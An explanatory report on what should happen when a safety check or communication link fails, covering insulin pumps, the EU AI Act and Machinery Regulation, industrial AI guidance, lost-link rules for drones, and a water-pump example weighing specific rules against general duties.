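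Insulet's rule of taking the lower rate protects against a programmed rate that is too high, but not one that is too low. Suppose a child's parents programmed 0.4 units an hour two years ago and the child now needs 0.8. In the Limited state, the pump would deliver 0.4, leaving the child 3.2 units short over an eight-hour night. Favouring the lower rate is sensible for an hour or two, because low glucose becomes dangerous faster than high glucose. It is harder to justify for a whole night, so the programmed rates are worth reviewing even when the pump seldom uses them.

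Exercise can make a correct preset rate too high, because active muscles take up more glucose. Users normally prepare by choosing an exercise setting. On the Omnipod 5, this raises the target to 150 mg/dL and cuts doses by about half, according to ADCES. On Control-IQ, it raises the target range to 140–160 mg/dL. A higher target can't reduce the dose if the pump has no reading to compare with it. A Control-IQ user has to turn off the automation before setting a temporary lower rate, and an Omnipod 5 user has to switch to manual mode. Swimming is exercise that can also interrupt the readings, because water blocks the radio signal between sensor and pump.

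Illness often has the opposite effect. An infection can raise the need for insulin well above the preset rate, and without readings neither the pump nor the user can track the rise in glucose. A leak or blockage is worse, because little insulin may reach the body even when the pump is set to the right rate. Someone who is ill and has no sensor readings should therefore test their blood glucose and ketones regularly instead of relying on the preset rate.

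The iLet, another automated pump, has no preset rates. When it loses the sensor, it prompts the user for finger-prick readings and continues to automate insulin from those for up to 72 hours. A fresh finger-prick reading is much better evidence than an old setting, and three days is normally enough time to replace a sensor. But after 72 hours the iLet stops delivering insulin until a sensor reconnects, and a person with type 1 diabetes can't go without insulin for long. ADCES calls a backup plan "vital" for anyone who might be without a sensor for more than 72 hours. The pump still displays the user's daily insulin doses, which can help the user work out how much to inject.

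## What laws and official guidance require when a check or a link fails

US rules for insulin pumps and California's rules for robotaxis each cover one kind of machine. Broader texts include the EU's AI Act and Machinery Regulation, joint guidance from security agencies in seven countries on AI in industrial plant, and the US Defense Department's directive on autonomy in weapons. These texts mostly describe faults, lost connections and human oversight, so a designer has to work out what they require of a gate that has no verdict.

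### The EU AI Act

The Act's rules on oversight and robustness apply only to "high-risk" AI systems. These include systems used in hiring, credit decisions and critical infrastructure, and those used as safety components in products such as medical devices. The rules usually would not cover an agent that edits code or issues refunds.

The European Commission's *Article 14*, on human oversight, requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able to intervene in its operation or interrupt it. It mentions a "stop" button or similar procedure that halts the system "in a safe state". The provider has to make this possible only "as appropriate and proportionate". The article doesn't specify which failures should trigger a stop, and a person has to notice the problem and act. It therefore offers little protection when that person is asleep or, like Waymo's remote staff during the San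 Francisco blackout, has too many other requests to answer.

One paragraph of Article 14 comes much closer to a rule for a missing verdict. It covers remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watchlist. An organisation may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. If the second reviewer never answers, the organisation can't act, so the rule fails closed. The two-person requirement doesn't apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law treats it as disproportionate.

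The European Commission's *Article 15* requires high-risk systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies within the system or its surroundings. This seems broad enough to cover two medical records that disagree or a checking service that times out. Providers "may" achieve robustness through redundancy, which "may" include backup or fail-safe plans, but the article doesn't prescribe a response.

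Recital 75 of the EU AI Act, reprinted by DATUREX, describes a fail-safe plan as a mechanism that lets a system safely interrupt its operation when it encounters certain anomalies or leaves preset limits. A backup plan could instead keep the system running. A provider can choose either, or another measure, but must be able to justify why the resulting system is resilient enough.

Neither article applies yet. The law reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Systems already on the market before the new dates are mostly exempt unless their design changes significantly, though those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

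### The EU Machinery Regulation

The EU's Machinery Regulation, which covers machines such as factory robots, cranes and diggers, deals with failed checks and lost links in more detail than the AI Act does. It applies from 20 January 2027. The *Corrigendum to Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, published in the Official Journal of the European Union, changed the date from 14 January.

Its general duty is to ensure that a hazardous situation does not result from a fault in a machine's control system, a failed or faulty wireless connection, or an interruption of the power supply or communication network. The machine must also not start unexpectedly when power or the network returns. This matters because the end of an outage can cause its own failures, as it did when a hospital's prescribing system came back and a patient missed his noon medicine.

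Some of the more detailed requirements match the behaviour of a safety gate, such as the rule that protective devices must "remain fully effective or give a stop command". Suppose a camera stops a robot arm whenever someone comes near. If the camera fails, it must fail closed by stopping the arm. It must also stop the arm if it freezes on an image of an empty floor, because it is no longer fully effective. But it will do so only if the designer has given it a way to detect a frozen image.

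The regulation treats stop commands differently from other commands. Once someone has given a stop command, a lost connection must not prevent the machine from stopping. A gate that checks every command should therefore let stop commands through even when it can't evaluate them.

Under the regulation, a remote-controlled mobile machine must automatically and immediately stop operating if it receives no validation signal "within a specified time". This signal is a regular message confirming that the link works. The machine must also stop in this way if the driver loses control or a safety-related part develops a fault.

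Following this rule alone could cause an accident. If a remote-controlled crane is holding a steel plate with an electromagnet and cuts all its power when the radio link fails, the plate falls. Another requirement prohibits a machine from dropping anything it holds when a connection fails, so the crane has to stop driving and lifting but keep the magnet powered.

Self-driving machines may have a remote supervisor who can stop them, start them or move them to a safe position. The machine must not be able to operate if this supervisory function isn't active. The supervisor may give these commands only while able to see the machine's movement and working area, directly or through a camera, and while the machine's protective devices are working. This is a good rule for moving the machine. Cruise's robotaxi dragged a pedestrian because it moved without detecting where she was. But the rule also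 covers stopping, so read literally, it would prevent a supervisor whose camera had failed from stopping the machine remotely. The machine's own control system must still perform its safety functions, so it should stop anyway if it detects the danger. Applying the visibility condition only to starting and moving would be safer.

The regulation can also require an independent body to assess the gate itself. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* gives a vision system that detects people as an example of AI that affects a machine's safety. Such a system needs this assessment if it ensures a safety function through machine learning and has "self-evolving" behaviour. When the system is built into a machine, the assessment covers only that system.

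Articles 14 and 15 of the AI Act won't apply directly to AI in machinery. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* explains that machinery previously faced overlapping duties under the Act and the Machinery Regulation. The European Commission must now add AI requirements to the Regulation that reflect those in the Act, and they must apply by 2 August 2028.

### Guidance for industrial plant

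Operational technology is the equipment and software that runs physical processes, such as water treatment and electricity supply. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) is voluntary guidance from nine agencies, led by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and its Australian counterpart.

Unlike Article 15, the guidance specifies a fallback. Any process that uses AI should be able to revert to traditional automation or manual control. Operators should set thresholds for switching, such as a minimum level of safety or performance for the AI's output. The AI should "fail gracefully", without disrupting critical operations, and emergency plans should explain how to bypass or replace it.

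Switching to an older controller doesn't help if it uses the same failed sensor as the AI. Manual control depends on people who still know how to run the plant, and CISA warns that staff may lose those skills if they rely heavily on AI. A company whose fallback is manual control should therefore have staff practise it regularly.

The guidance also advises companies to ask whether a vendor's AI can work on site or without a continuous internet connection. If it can, a lost connection may not require a fallback.

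The agencies say large language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions for such plants. They also want companies to limit AI's active control of equipment without a person involved. Problems can escalate before operators notice them, so the agencies suggest building in points where a person has to intervene. Under the guidance, each company decides the thresholds, the time allowed for the switch and the number of trained staff.

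### Weapons that lose communications

The US Defense Department defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one that attacks only targets a human operator has selected. Under the 2012 version of the department's Directive 3000.09, if communications failed or degraded, such a weapon on a drone or other unmanned platform was not to select and attack a target that an authorised operator hadn't already selected. The department reissued the directive in 2023, so the wording now in force may differ.

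The rule prohibits only one action, so a drone that has lost its link can still fly home, circle or land. This is better than an order to "stop", which an aircraft in flight can't safely follow.

But the rule doesn't prevent an attack on a target the operator had already selected, even if that selection has gone stale. Suppose an operator selects a lorry on an empty road and then loses contact with the drone. If the lorry parks outside a school ten minutes later, it is still the selected target. The 2012 directive partly addressed this by separately requiring weapons to complete an attack within a time consistent with the operator's intentions, or else end it or seek further human input. A drone without a link can't seek input, so it has to end the attack once that time has passed. Like the expiry on a payment approval, the time limit doesn't protect against changes that happen before it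 runs out.

The lost-link rule also covered only semi-autonomous weapons. A rule against selecting new targets without an operator would be of little use for a weapon designed to select its own, because it does that even when the link is working. The directive instead required senior officials to review most such weapons before development and again before use.

### What "stop" means for a water pump

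Suppose an AI system that adjusts the pumps for a town's drinking water loses its pressure readings. Stopping the pumps abruptly can send a pressure wave through the pipes and burst one. Even if the pumps stop gradually, the water tower holds only 600 cubic metres and the town uses 200 an hour, so the tower is empty after three hours. Firefighters then have no water, and dirty groundwater can seep into the pipes.

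Leaving the pumps at their last speed is safe only for a while. If they were delivering 300 cubic metres an hour, the tower would gain 100 an hour and eventually overflow. A float switch in the tower could instead start a pump when the level is low and stop it gently when the tower is full. This fallback needs only the water level, so it still works when the pressure readings are missing.

| Text | What it would require here | What it leaves open |
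|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14 | A person can intervene, or halt the AI system in a safe state | What the pumps do after the AI halts |
| AI Act, Article 15 | As much resilience to faults as possible | Whether to install the float switch |
| Machinery Regulation | A control fault or lost connection creates no hazard | Which fallback achieves this |
| Operational-technology guidance | A return to traditional automation or manual control, though this is voluntary | When to switch, and who takes over |

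Article 14 avoids the worst reading of "stop" because it concerns halting the AI system, not necessarily the equipment it controls. An operator could switch off the AI and leave the pumps to the float switch. The article's words "safe state" also rule out a stop button that cuts power to the pumps and leaves the town without water. But they don't help the designer find a safe state, and some systems have none. When the autopilot disconnected on Air France 447, the automation halted and the aircraft flew on, which was safe only if the pilots could take over. (The AI Act doesn't apply directly to aircraft. The EU has to take its requirements into account when it writes aviation rules for AI safety components.)

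The Machinery Regulation explicitly addresses dangerous stops. It normally requires machines to have an emergency stop, but not if one "would not lessen the risk", either because it wouldn't shorten the stopping time or because it wouldn't allow the special measures the danger requires. An emergency stop must act as quickly as possible "without creating additional risks" and must trigger protective movements where necessary, such as opening a press that has trapped someone's hand.

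The industrial guidance fits the pumps best because it is written for processes that have to continue. It describes the kind of fallback the town needs and doesn't default to stopping, but a water company can ignore it. The method in the lost-link rule for weapons would also work for pumps. A rule could forbid the AI from changing the pump speed without a recent pressure reading, while still letting the float switch run the pumps.

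### The case for specific rules

A specific rule states what must happen after a particular failure, as the Machinery Regulation does for a remote-controlled machine that loses its validation signal. An inspector can test compliance by switching off the transmitter and measuring how far the machine travels. The manufacturer knows the test in advance, and a buyer can repeat it.

Even this rule doesn't set an important number, the "specified time". Suppose a digger moves at 2 metres a second and needs 1 metre to brake. After losing the signal, it travels 2 metres if the limit is half a second and 3 metres if the limit is one second.

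The shorter limit is safer for anyone standing nearby but causes more needless stops. Suppose the radio link drops out 1,000 times a shift for an average of 0.1 seconds, and a dropout is equally likely to end at any moment. The chance that one lasts longer than t seconds is then:

e^(−t/0.1)

With a half-second limit, about seven dropouts a shift would stop the digger, compared with about one every 22 shifts with a one-second limit. If the digger keeps stopping for no good reason, workers may look for a way to disable the check. The extra metre may be worth accepting on a fenced site with nobody inside, but probably not beside a public footpath. Legislators can't know which kind of site a machine will work on, which is a good reason to let the manufacturer set the limit.

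A specific rule also doesn't cover failures that it doesn't name. For example, the digger's validation signal might arrive on time while the driver's video runs three seconds late. The digger would keep moving even though the driver was steering by stale video. The general duty covers this case, because it says a "faulty connection" must not lead to a hazardous situation.

A badly chosen specific rule can be worse than none. If a law had required robotaxis to pull over after every collision, Cruise's car would have been obeying it when it dragged the pedestrian. A rule that forbids an action carries less of this risk than one that requires a particular manoeuvre, because it leaves other responses available, but it can still cause harm if the forbidden action is the one needed.

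### The case for general duties

A general duty can cover machines and failures that lawmakers did not foresee. The requirement that lost communication must not create a hazard applies to a crane, a digger and a water pump, although each needs a different fallback. The US rule that insulin pumps maintain safe therapy when a connection fails is similarly general.

A manufacturer may not know whether a fallback is good enough under the Machinery Regulation until an assessor or a court decides. In *Request for postponement of the application of cybersecurity and AI-related provisions* (2025), industry groups worried that different people would interpret parts of the regulation differently. CECIMO's *Joint industry call on cybersecurity and Machinery Regulation* (2026) says that key cybersecurity requirements lack clarity and technical standards, including the requirement to protect safety-critical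 software and data adequately against corruption. Both statements come from companies that wanted more time and lower costs, but the problem is real and also affects other requirements. For example, control systems must withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts to create a hazard. An attacker can force a machine into its fallback by jamming a radio link, and the regulation doesn't specify how much jamming the machine has to withstand.

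In the EU, technical standards are supposed to supply the missing detail. A manufacturer that follows an officially recognised standard can presume that its product meets the requirements the standard covers. But standards can arrive late. Draft minutes of the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026) show that the standards bodies were aiming to publish a standard on protecting machines against corrupted software and data in October 2026, three months before the machinery regulation applies. In April the Commission still expected the requirements to apply on time. Late standards were one of the main reasons legislators postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules, by 16 months for stand-alone systems. A general duty that nobody can test yet may therefore protect people later than a specific rule would.

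The crane with the magnet is a good argument for using both a specific rule and a general duty. The rule makes the crane react when the link fails, and the duty prevents it from reacting in a way that drops the plate. Legislators should specifically forbid actions they can identify as almost never safe without a working check, such as moving a machine that nobody can see, and the general duty can cover other actions.

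Lawmakers could make the general duty easier to test without choosing the fallback themselves. Article 15 already requires providers to declare a high-risk system's accuracy in its instructions. A similar rule could make them declare what the system does when each important check or link fails, and how soon. For the water pumps, the provider might declare that the float switch takes over within ten seconds after the pressure readings stop. An inspector could then test this by disconnecting the pressure sensor and timing how long the float switch takes to take over.
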